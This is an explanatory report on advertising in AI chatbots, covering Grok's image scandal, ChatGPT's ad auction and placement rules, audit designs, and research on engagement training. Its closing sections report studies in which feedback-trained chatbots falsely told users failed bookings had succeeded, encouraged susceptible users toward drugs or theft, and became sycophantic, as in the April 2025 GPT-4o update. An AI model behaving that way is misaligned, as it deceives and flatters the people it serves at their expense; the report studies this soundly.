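By 9 January, X had limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, a move critics called "insulting" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Fewer people could then make such images, but the feature also became a reason to subscribe. The change would have done little to reassure an advertiser worried about appearing near the images.

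X went further on 14 January. It said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026). By then, California's attorney general was investigating whether the images broke state law. X also promised to stop Grok from generating images of undressed real people wherever such images are illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

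That wording suggests X was responding mainly to legal risk, since advertisers would presumably object to the images whether or not they were legal. The restrictions also followed official warnings and investigations, which fits this explanation. However, the timing does not prove that regulators caused the restrictions, because victims, journalists and politicians were criticising X at the same time.

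Advertisers reacted much less visibly. ISBA, which represents British advertisers, said its members were shocked. But Burger King, ESPN, Paramount+, State Farm and T-Mobile ran ads on X during the scandal, according to Popular Information. No large brand seems to have publicly left X over the images.

It is unclear from revenue figures whether other advertisers left quietly. Digital Applied reports that X's ad revenue fell in the first quarter of 2026, but SpaceX attributed part of the fall to a rebuild of X's advertising system. Digital Applied also wrongly says that ad revenue fell in 2025, so its account should be treated with caution. If the fall in early 2026 was real, the scandal may have contributed to it, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the rebuild.

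This lack of reaction is striking because brand safety should affect Grok more than most chatbots, as its answers appear publicly on a network that depends heavily on ads. The most cautious advertisers may have already left, leaving companies that were willing to tolerate X. Brands may also have feared a lawsuit or political retaliation. X's suit was still before Judge Boyle in January 2026, so companies that left together risked appearing to support its claim of a conspiracy.

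### What makes advertisers leave

The withdrawals from YouTube support the idea that publicity matters more than average toxicity. Advertisers had tolerated, or failed to notice, bad placements for years before The Times named the brands involved. Many advertisers also left X in 2023 after a report about particular brands. In both cases, executives suddenly had to explain where their ads were running.

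Publicity alone does not reliably make advertisers leave. Grok's images received worldwide coverage, and Popular Information named companies that were still advertising on X. The Facebook boycott, in contrast, needed no new discovery about ads, because campaigners gave companies a date, a list to join and an easy way to return. A scandal may therefore be more likely to cause a withdrawal when brands lose little by leaving and others are leaving too. Legal limits on joint action make a joint withdrawal less likely in the US.

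These cases are also a biased sample, because a company that quietly avoids a toxic website doesn't make the news. Well-known withdrawals will therefore tend to involve publicity, whatever the usual reason for leaving. X's ad revenue was still 59% below its 2021 level three years after the takeover, which could reflect lasting concern about its content as well as past publicity. A proper test would compare ad spending on a platform with regular measurements of how toxic its posts were, which none of the four cases includes.

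### Why X lost more than Facebook

The figures fit the claim that a platform with many small advertisers loses less revenue when advertisers leave. Facebook would have lost about 16% of its revenue if all of its top 100 advertisers had left. X lost about 49% between 2021 and 2023, so either it depended much more on large advertisers or many smaller ones left as well.

Time was probably just as important. The loss over a year can be estimated as follows:

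annual loss = large advertisers' share of revenue × share of spending they cut × months away ÷ 12

For Facebook, this gives 0.16 × 0.12 × 1 ÷ 12, or about 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the same advertisers had cut their spending by half for a full year, the loss would have been 8%. Facebook's boycott had an end date from the start, whereas the companies that left X had no agreed date to return, and X's owner insulted them.

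Google's search business also limited the damage, because AT&T and Verizon kept buying search ads even though they objected to YouTube. Whether an AI company could withstand a similar withdrawal by advertisers would depend on how many it has and how much it earns from subscriptions and business customers.

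## How ads are placed and priced in AI assistants

OpenAI has far fewer advertisers than the 9 million Facebook had in 2020, but the number is growing quickly. More than 100,000 had run campaigns in ChatGPT by 21 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. There were 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The October figure includes every advertiser since the February launch, so fewer are probably active at any one time.

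During the pilot, OpenAI required advertisers to spend at least $50,000. It dropped that minimum in May 2026 when it expanded its self-service buying tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Small and medium-sized businesses now provide what OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) calls "a material share" of the ad business. OpenAI has not published its largest advertisers' share, which would help show how much a boycott could cost.

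By 31 August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month. The annual rate is more than half of X's ad revenue for 2025, but less than $1 for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. OpenAI also sells subscriptions, business products and access to its models, so it could probably survive losing advertisers more easily than X could.

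### From a question to an ad

OpenAI shows ads on ChatGPT's Free plan and low-cost Go plan, but not on the Plus, Pro or business plans. It also shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers.

The ad system then searches for ads that fit the conversation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it turns the chat into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Ads whose numbers are close to the chat's become possible matches. An ad for a pet-hair vacuum should be a close match even if it never mentions sofas.

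Next, a language model reads the conversation and proposes candidate ads. It interprets what the user wants across several messages, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). In this case, it could consider the dog, the small flat and the wish for quiet together.

Software checks each candidate ad for eligibility, relevance and engagement (presumably the chance of a click). Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates. An auction then chooses the ad and sets its price. A final check can still drop the ad if it is inappropriate or arrives too late to display.

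The winning ad appears below ChatGPT's answer with a label, the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. A separate model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) describes a final step, after reviews of the advertiser and the ad, in which OpenAI decides whether the conversation is suitable for ads. OpenAI has not published exactly how this step fits with the checks before and after the auction. The order matters for toxic answers because a check that runs before ChatGPT finishes writing cannot catch an insult in the last sentence.

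### How the auction sets a price

Advertisers set the most they will pay per thousand impressions (CPM) or per click (CPC). OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also have the system look for people likely to buy or sign up, although in one version of this option they still pay per click.

OpenAI calls its auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In a second-price auction, the winner pays only enough to beat the runner-up. Relevance weighting means that a fitting ad can beat a poorly matched one with a higher bid. OpenAI has not published its weights, but a common method is to multiply each bid by the expected number of clicks. For the question about quiet vacuum cleaners, this might give:

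| Ad | Maximum bid per click | Expected clicks per 1,000 displays | Value of 1,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | $5.00 | 8 | $40.00 |
| Quiet vacuum for pet hair | $3.50 | 15 | $52.50 |

The quiet vacuum wins despite its lower bid. Its maker pays just enough per click to match the value of the robot vacuum's bid:

price per click = runner-up's bid × runner-up's click rate ÷ winner's click rate

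Here this is $5.00 × 8 ÷ 15, or about $2.67.

During OpenAI's pilot, advertisers could pay only for the number of times their ads were shown (CPM pricing). By the end of August, most campaigns used bids per click (CPC) or bids aimed at outcomes such as purchases. A user who argues with ChatGPT for an hour can earn OpenAI money under CPM pricing just by seeing more ads, but under CPC pricing only by clicking on one. With CPC pricing, a short conversation about vacuum cleaners may therefore be worth more to OpenAI than a long argument, even if neither contains offensive language.

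### What answer independence covers

OpenAI's stated principle of answer independence is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeats this. The services, models and code that handle ads are separate from those that generate answers, and ChatGPT can still reply on time if the ad system fails. A vacuum maker, for example, can buy the space under an answer, but OpenAI does not sell it a place in ChatGPT's recommendations.

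This separation mainly protects against paid recommendations. It does not determine how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers. The company could train ChatGPT to encourage longer conversations, which would create more ad space, without letting the ad system influence any particular answer.

The separation also removes one way that advertisers' objections could improve ChatGPT's behaviour. A YouTube creator who gets a yellow icon knows which video lost ad revenue and can change the next one. If ChatGPT insults a user and the ad system withholds an ad, no step in OpenAI's published process uses that lost revenue to correct the model. OpenAI's staff would have to notice the pattern and change the training.

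Outsiders would struggle to check whether ads influence answers. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define the influence of advertising as a difference between two probabilities. In simplified form:

influence = chance of recommending the product with advertising − chance without it

If ChatGPT recommended a particular vacuum in 12% of answers with advertising and 10% without it, advertising's influence on that recommendation would be two percentage points. Asking the same question from free and paid accounts would not prove that ads caused any difference in the answers, because the two plans may use different models.

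Qiu and Mei distinguish four kinds of influence: mentioning a product, framing a subject, steering the user towards an action and shaping long-term preferences. Product mentions are the easiest to spot. As of May 2026, they knew of no publicly documented system in use that sold places within an AI's generated text by open auction. They also cite experiments in which people often failed to notice ads that researchers had inserted into a chatbot's answers, which is a good reason to keep ads visibly separate.

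OpenAI is testing an ad format that is less clearly separated from the chatbot's answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let people click a business's ad and then talk to an agent the business sponsors. Users would probably see the agent as the company's representative, so an insult from it could embarrass the sponsor more than an insult above an ordinary ad. Advertisers might therefore insist on polite sponsored agents even if they paid little attention to ChatGPT's other answers.

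### Which conversations can carry ads

OpenAI's placement policy of 20 November 2026 excludes two groups of conversations from advertising. "Brand-unsafe contexts" contain content that could embarrass advertisers or that breaks OpenAI's usage rules. "Sensitive user contexts" involve people in difficult or vulnerable situations, where an ad could feel intrusive. The table gives the main examples. Its last column is an interpretation of the wording, because OpenAI does not state whose words count.

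| Conversation | What the policy excludes | Whose words could trigger the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | Demeaning, threatening or abusive content | The user's or ChatGPT's |
| Profanity | Explicit swearing, vulgar insults or obscene language central to the content | The user's or ChatGPT's |
| Sexual content | Sexual or erotic material | The user's or ChatGPT's |
| Misinformation | Invented claims or conspiracy stories presented as legitimate | The user's or ChatGPT's |
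| Politics | Advocacy, persuasion or campaigning on elections, candidates or public policy | The user's or ChatGPT's |
| Crime and misuse | Requests to hack, defraud, stalk or get around safeguards | The user's |
| Emotional dependence | Exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, or using it in place of human support | Mainly the user's, although ChatGPT may encourage the attachment |
| Personal distress | Grief, loneliness, serious illness, or severe legal or financial trouble | The user's |

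The list also covers graphic violence, self-harm, terrorism, weapons, gambling, alcohol, tobacco, disasters and contentious social issues. OpenAI considers the subject, whether it is central to the discussion and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference does not necessarily rule out ads. For example, someone who mentions a divorce while asking about removal vans might still see an ad, but someone who asks how to cope with the divorce should not.

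OpenAI's ad rules are broader than YouTube's in some respects. A calm documentary on a difficult subject can earn full ad revenue on YouTube, and GARM's framework gave educational treatment a lower risk grade. But OpenAI warns that an educational or fictional setting does not automatically make a conversation eligible for ads. Its policy also has no equivalent of YouTube's middle category, in which a video may earn limited ad revenue.

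Many of the excluded conversations are civil. A widow who asks for help with a eulogy should see no ads, and neither should a student who asks for a polite speech in favour of a higher minimum wage. The number of conversations without ads would therefore be a poor measure of ChatGPT's toxicity. If OpenAI wanted more ad space, it could gain some by having ChatGPT avoid politics and personal problems, without making its answers less toxic.

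OpenAI also bars ads for gambling, alcohol, dating apps, adult companion apps and political causes, and it rejects ads that make false health claims or promise guaranteed financial returns. Automated systems do most of the reviews, and people handle some of the riskier or less certain cases.

These restrictions should prevent less reputable advertisers from buying the space in ChatGPT that cautious brands avoid. On YouTube's conspiracy videos, such advertisers replaced cautious brands. OpenAI's placement rules also bar all advertisers from hateful conversations, including those willing to appear there. If OpenAI enforces both sets of rules, hateful conversations should earn no ad revenue.

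### How the rules apply to ChatGPT's own words

Suppose a user politely asks about a neighbour's religion and ChatGPT replies with a slur. The user's question wouldn't rule out an ad, but the reply falls under the policy on hateful content. The same applies if ChatGPT presents a conspiracy theory as fact or swears heavily without prompting. In these cases, OpenAI would lose an ad because of its own model's behaviour, and that penalty might encourage the company to change the model.

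This works only if the placement check reads ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's stated approach covers the "content and context of conversations", which would naturally include the answers. But ads can arrive too late to display, which suggests the ad system works while ChatGPT is writing or soon afterwards. The last check could read the finished answer before the ad appears, but neither OpenAI's policy nor EconoTimes' description confirms that it does.

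The check might also treat an earlier reply differently from the latest one. If ChatGPT was abusive ten messages ago and the conversation has since moved on to hiking boots, an ad below the latest answer would appear far from the abuse. The policy emphasises whether a subject is central, which suggests that OpenAI might allow this ad. A screenshot of the whole conversation could still embarrass the advertiser.

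The policy does not appear to cover several kinds of bad behaviour. ChatGPT could be condescending or needlessly provocative without using slurs or obscenities. It could also be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, it could tell a user that a hopeless business plan was brilliant, and an ad for accounting software could appear underneath.

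The rule on emotional dependence goes further than GARM's categories. OpenAI should show no ads in conversations that reveal that a user has become exclusively attached to ChatGPT or given up human support. A chatbot that fostered such attachment would lose some of the ad space that the extra use created. But the rule applies only once the dependence is visible and unhealthy, so a chatbot could still show ads to people it had flattered into staying for another half hour.

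### What advertisers can control

Advertisers have less control over placement in ChatGPT than on YouTube. According to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide on a personal website, they can write a "context hint" of up to 280 characters describing the conversations where their product would be relevant. For example, a tent maker could write that its ad suits people planning a first camping trip. These hints guide placement but do not guarantee that the ad will appear in such conversations.

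Advertisers can also exclude custom audiences and choose locations, but they have less power to specify which conversations trigger an ad, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT ads add exclusions, but targeting controls still lag*. A company could exclude its existing customers, for instance, but that would not keep its ad away from an offensive answer.

The Negative Phrases setting, which lets a company block its ads from appearing with particular words, is more relevant to brand safety. *ChatGPT Ads quietly adds negative phrases* (Fletcher, 2026) reported in August that the setting had appeared in a British advertiser's account before any public announcement. In October, OpenAI announced that the setting was available to "qualifying advertisers" with narrow placement requirements.

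This tool probably has the same weakness as keyword lists on the web. If an airline blocked "crash", its ads would not appear beside harmless questions about a crashing laptop, but they could still appear when a user writes that a plane "went down", unless OpenAI's own rules blocked ads in that conversation. It is unclear whether the blocked words have to appear in the user's message, ChatGPT's answer or either.

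Negative Phrases work better for enforcing a brand's individual preferences than for avoiding general toxicity, because no list of words could cover every way a chatbot might demean someone. OpenAI's published controls also have no equivalent of YouTube's three inventory types, which let advertisers choose how much profanity to accept. Advertisers have to rely on OpenAI's judgement for most kinds of content.

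OpenAI has made deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software connects advertisers with sellers of ad space, to fill unused space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers can set budgets, enter bids and upload ads through these platforms. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026) explains that OpenAI still chooses the ads and where they appear.

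ChatGPT's advertisers cannot use the pre-bid filtering available on the open web, because OpenAI does not show them the conversations. An OpenAI executive said in the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that the company has to match ads to conversations itself for the same reason. Advertisers are "bringing the budgets and we control the decisioning", he said.

Keeping chats private is good for users, but it weakens the pressure advertisers could put on OpenAI. They cannot bid less for conversations in which ChatGPT has been rude if they do not know which conversations those are. They could lower all their bids or stop advertising, but they would do so only if they lost confidence in OpenAI generally.

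### Independent checks

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it was developing brand-suitability pilots with the outside verification firms DoubleVerify and IAS. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes the pilots as part of its work on "new ways to understand brand suitability".

Lidiane Jones, the chief executive of IAS, said the company would test OpenAI's safeguards across "a broad and evolving range of scenarios" while protecting the privacy of real conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*. This suggests that IAS will use test conversations, at least in part. DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, also promised independent measurement that would respect privacy, but gave no details of the method.

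Test conversations could show how often OpenAI's safeguards fail in each situation. If IAS ran 1,000 hateful conversations and saw ads in three, the failure rate for that test would be 0.3%. To estimate how many ads appear beside hate in ordinary use, IAS would also need to know how many real conversations are hateful:

share of conversations with an ad beside hate = share that are hateful × failure rate

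If one conversation in 1,000 were hateful and the safeguards failed to block ads in 0.3% of those, ads would appear in three hateful conversations out of every million conversations overall. On a service as large as ChatGPT, that could still mean many such ads in a week. A low failure rate may therefore reassure advertisers about the typical placement, but the risk of an embarrassing screenshot would remain.

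Whether the pilots give OpenAI a reason to change ChatGPT's behaviour depends on which conversations the firms test. If every test begins with an abusive user, the results will only show how well OpenAI keeps ads away from abusive users. The firms would need to test conversations in which ChatGPT is abusive to a civil user to find out whether OpenAI withholds ads because of ChatGPT's answers.

Some large advertisers may spend little until they get such evidence. Claire Holubowskyj, an analyst at Enders Analysis, told Digiday that outside verification was "a requirement" because OpenAI will not share chats. Zagorski also told Digiday that clients wanted more transparency before they moved beyond test budgets, though his company sells verification and so benefits if advertisers believe this. The number of advertisers grew before the October announcement, so many companies were willing to buy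 ads without outside verification.

### Ads in other AI assistants

Only some of the major assistants show ads beside their answers. The table draws mainly on Qiu and Mei's comparison of official documents from May 2026.

| Assistant | Ads beside its answers | How companies buy them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer on the Free and Go plans | CPM or CPC bids through OpenAI or its partners |
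| Google AI Overviews | Above, below or, in some markets, within the overview | Existing Google ad campaigns |
| Google AI Mode | Yes | Existing Google ad campaigns |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | Existing Microsoft ad campaigns |
| Meta AI | None disclosed | Companies buy ads elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
| Grok | Announced in August 2025, but without official documentation by May 2026 | Unclear |
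| Claude | None | Not available |

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear with search results, while AI Mode is a more conversational form of search. *LLM Ads Explained*, which its publisher last reviewed in late August 2026, reports that Google and Microsoft fill their AI ad space from existing campaigns. An advertiser's ads may therefore appear beside an AI answer without a separate campaign.

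Ads in AI Overviews could make search advertising riskier for brands. The search ads that AT&T and Verizon kept running in 2017 appeared beside links to other people's websites, but an ad in an AI Overview appears beside text that Google's own model wrote. If that text were offensive, Google could not blame a website or a video creator.

Microsoft's Copilot chooses ads based on the whole conversation in a session, which should help it recognise context that a single message lacks. It introduces each ad with an "ad voice", Microsoft's term for a passage that explains how the ad relates to the conversation. Microsoft also added term exclusions to its ad tools in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ad exclusions give brands safeguards as targeting gaps persist*.

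Meta can use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose which ads they see across its platforms, but Qiu and Mei found no disclosed paid ads within the chats. If someone discusses hiking with Meta AI, an ad for boots might appear later on Instagram. The ad would not appear beside the assistant's answer, so a rude answer would not directly cause Meta to lose an ad. Advertisers might still object if the assistant caused a scandal.

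Musk offered in 2025 to sell places in Grok's answers, but Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of a paid product within the assistant, so they left Grok out of their comparison. Grok's public replies on X can still appear near ordinary ads in the feed, which X sells under its own rules.

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. It has also ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers and product placements that users have not asked for. Because Claude carries no ads, advertisers' brand-safety rules cannot restrain it directly, but Anthropic's customers might still leave if Claude behaved badly.

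Perplexity, an AI search company, has also moved away from ads. It lets users in the United States buy products through its service, but advertisers cannot pay to appear among the related products. A toxic answer to a shopper might lose Perplexity a sale, but it would not place a brand beside offensive text against its owner's wishes.

### What audits can show

Outside researchers have begun to study ChatGPT's ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Finding out whether OpenAI keeps ads out of unsuitable conversations would require a separate test of the placement rules.

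Such a test would need many conversations, because a small sample can easily miss rare mistakes. If unsuitable placements occurred on average once in every 1,000 questions, a test of 500 questions would find none about 61% of the time.

Auditors could also count how often ads appear on topics such as health and politics. A high rate would not necessarily mean that OpenAI was breaking its rules on personal health and political content, because both topics include many questions that the rules allow. For example, "Which foods contain the most fibre?" does not reveal a sensitive condition, and "When does the new parliament first meet?" does not ask ChatGPT to campaign for anyone.

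The rate for a topic mixes permitted and prohibited placements:

topic rate = share eligible × ad rate when eligible + share ineligible × ad rate when ineligible

Only the second part of the sum measures rule violations. Suppose 70% of an auditor's health questions were eligible for ads, and ChatGPT showed an ad on 40% of those and on none of the others. The overall rate would be 0.70 × 40%, or 28%, with no violations. The same rate could also include many violations, if a large share of the ads appeared with questions about users' illnesses.

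To tell these cases apart, auditors would have to check each question and answer against the policy in force on the day of the test, then count the ads shown with those that were ineligible. OpenAI last revised its policy in November 2026, so auditors would need to judge results from before then against an earlier version.

Comparisons between assistants are also hard to interpret. If Google's AI Mode showed fewer ads on health questions than ChatGPT, Google might have stricter rules, but it might also show fewer ads in AI Mode on every topic, or have fewer advertisers who want to reach people asking about health. A comparison with harmless topics would help. If both assistants showed ads equally often on questions about garden furniture, but AI Mode showed fewer on health questions, stricter health rules at Google would be a more likely explanation.

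OpenAI has made deals to fill unused ad space, which suggests that some suitable conversations have no ad because no advertiser wanted the space. A missing ad therefore does not show that OpenAI considered a conversation unsafe.

### Testing toxic answers

No published audit appears to have varied the toxicity of ChatGPT's answers while keeping the user's messages the same. It is therefore unclear whether an abusive answer is less likely to carry an ad than a polite one. A suitable experiment would compare four kinds of conversation:

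| | Polite answer | Abusive answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite user** | Normal ad rate | Shows the penalty for ChatGPT's own words |
| **Abusive user** | Shows the penalty for the user's words | Shows the combined penalty |

OpenAI would have a financial reason to make ChatGPT's answers more polite if ads disappeared from polite users' conversations when ChatGPT was abusive, because better answers would bring the ads back. It would have little such reason if ads disappeared whenever the user was abusive, however ChatGPT replied.

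The number of conversations researchers would need depends on how often ChatGPT normally shows ads. If ads normally appeared in 3% of conversations and abusive answers halved that rate, about 1,500 conversations with each kind of answer would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the normal rate were 30%, about 120 of each would be enough to detect a halving. Researchers would need more if conversations from the same account tend to have similar results.

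It would be harder to get ChatGPT to write abusive answers to polite questions. A researcher could ask for shopping advice in the style of a foul-mouthed comedian, but the ad system might react to that request rather than the answer. OpenAI could avoid this problem by giving its placement check the same user message with two different replies. It doesn't appear to have published the results of such a test.

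## Does training for engagement make chatbots toxic?

Engagement training rewards a model for user approval, message counts or return visits. Chatbots that companies and researchers have trained this way have mostly flattered their users, and in some simulations have misled them. There is little evidence that this training produces insults or hate in private conversations.

The difference from social media makes sense. An inflammatory post can draw strangers into a quarrel, and people click on toxic posts even when they dislike them. In a private chat, a chatbot can provoke only the user, who can close the app. The evidence differs for four possible results of engagement training: insults and hate, sensational falsehoods, flattery, and emotional dependence.

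### How engagement becomes a reward

Developers first have to score each reply based on what users do. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, published an early method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* by Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023). They labelled past replies by what the user did next. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages and did not ask the chatbot to rewrite it.

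A small "reward model" then learned from millions of these examples to predict whether a new reply would be engaging. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed only the one with the highest score.

This method changes which replies people see but leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. Developers can change the chatbot with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and developers score them, then adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

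Chai tried three rewards on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table compares each group with users whose app had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues found that rewarding a chatbot for keeping users chatting lengthened conversations the most, but training it to avoid replies that users wanted rewritten increased return visits twice as much. Most users would presumably ask for a rewrite if a chatbot unexpectedly insulted them, so a company that wants return visits has a reason to avoid insults. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured how much people used the app, not the tone of the replies.

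Meta has trained its chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Human raters chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Other models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write back within ten minutes, and Meta used these predictions to select training examples.

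In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, seven of eight new versions raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in what Meta calls engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. Engagement training is therefore already in use for chatbots that offer companionship and entertainment. Nie and colleagues contrast these chatbots with assistants such as ChatGPT, which people mainly expect to be helpful and truthful.

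### Falsehoods written for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* by El and Zou (2025) is the best-known evidence that competition for attention corrupts language models. The researchers trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the social media task, a model wrote two posts about the same news article. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who each chose a favourite. The researchers trained the model on the winning posts and, in the version shown below, also on the readers' comments.

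They used GPT-4o to check the posts for false claims and for encouragement of harmful behaviour.

| Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Posts with disinformation, before and after | Posts encouraging harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Disinformation rose by 188.6% for Qwen, the figure highlighted in the paper's summary, but fell by 29% for Llama. Averaged across the two models, the share of posts with disinformation rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. The share of posts encouraging harm rose by only about three posts per thousand for Qwen and four for Llama.

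Some of the falsehoods were also minor. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article had reported at least 78. The models' messages in the election task came closer to provocation. After training, the share of campaign messages with populist language, such as a warning about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

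El and Zou did not check for insults or hate. Training made Llama's sales pitches more appealing to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons. But El and Zou tested the social media posts only on simulated readers.

A chatbot gains less from exaggerating the news because its answer to one person does not compete with other posts in a feed. It can still win approval by telling users false things they want to hear.

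### Flattery and user approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 8B and repeatedly adjusted it to earn more approval from users simulated by another language model. In one task, the chatbot's booking tool failed but the user could not see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the problem, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

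In another task, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft, and some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It identified them from signs in their background information, such as gullibility.

Adding standard safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but the booking chatbot then began to talk users out of their trips instead of lying about the bookings. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so their experiments show what training can do if such users exist but don't measure how common they are.

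About five months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update, which included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

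Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then, and it launched the update because of the users' positive reactions. It changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

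In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, may have together caused the problem. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT did not yet carry ads, so the episode shows that a company can end up with a more flattering chatbot without any pressure to create ad space.

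A randomised test at Meta better isolates the effect of user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI assistant to attract "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. They combined a reward for love reactions with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and varied only the weight given to love reactions.

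| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The trained versions became more cheerful but not more provocative. Their safety scores fell, perhaps partly because users rarely send love reactions to a chatbot that refuses a request. Love reactions were still rare after the 28% increase, which took them from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies.

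The model said goodbye more often because people tend to send hearts when a conversation ends. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training for approval can therefore end chats early, even though people often treat approval and time spent as the same kind of engagement. New users who sent more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, but this correlation does not show that a warmer tone brought them back.

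### Whether flattery brings people back

People seem to like and trust sycophantic chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in a sycophantic model's ability and integrity. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose the one they would most like to continue with.

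The sycophantic chatbot won 54.6% of the votes, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%, but not which came second. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

People do not necessarily use a chatbot more because they say they prefer it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot's respect for them at 3.66 on average, compared with 4.47 for a highly sycophantic one. Yet discussions with the two were about the same length, at 3.57 exchanges with the objective chatbot and 3.28 with the highly sycophantic one. This result does not support the idea that flattery makes people talk for longer, although such short discussions leave little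 room for a difference to appear.

The most direct evidence on return visits comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) used a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, such as agreeing with the chatbot, complaining about it or returning within a few days. They then used different combinations of these predictions to choose between possible replies.

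Choosing replies by predicted return visits alone worked poorly, because a single reply has little visible effect on whether someone comes back days later. Choosing replies that users would agree with produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that a balanced mix of signals did. Rewards for agreement and similar signals also led users to write shorter messages and mention less distress. The researchers thought this was because users revealed less about themselves, not because their wellbeing improved.

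A reward for longer user messages, by contrast, increased the share of exchanges in which users expressed distress by 2.4 percentage points and lowered predicted return visits by 1.1 points. Longer messages can thus mean that someone is dwelling on a problem. Such engagement would earn OpenAI little because its rules keep ads away from personal distress.

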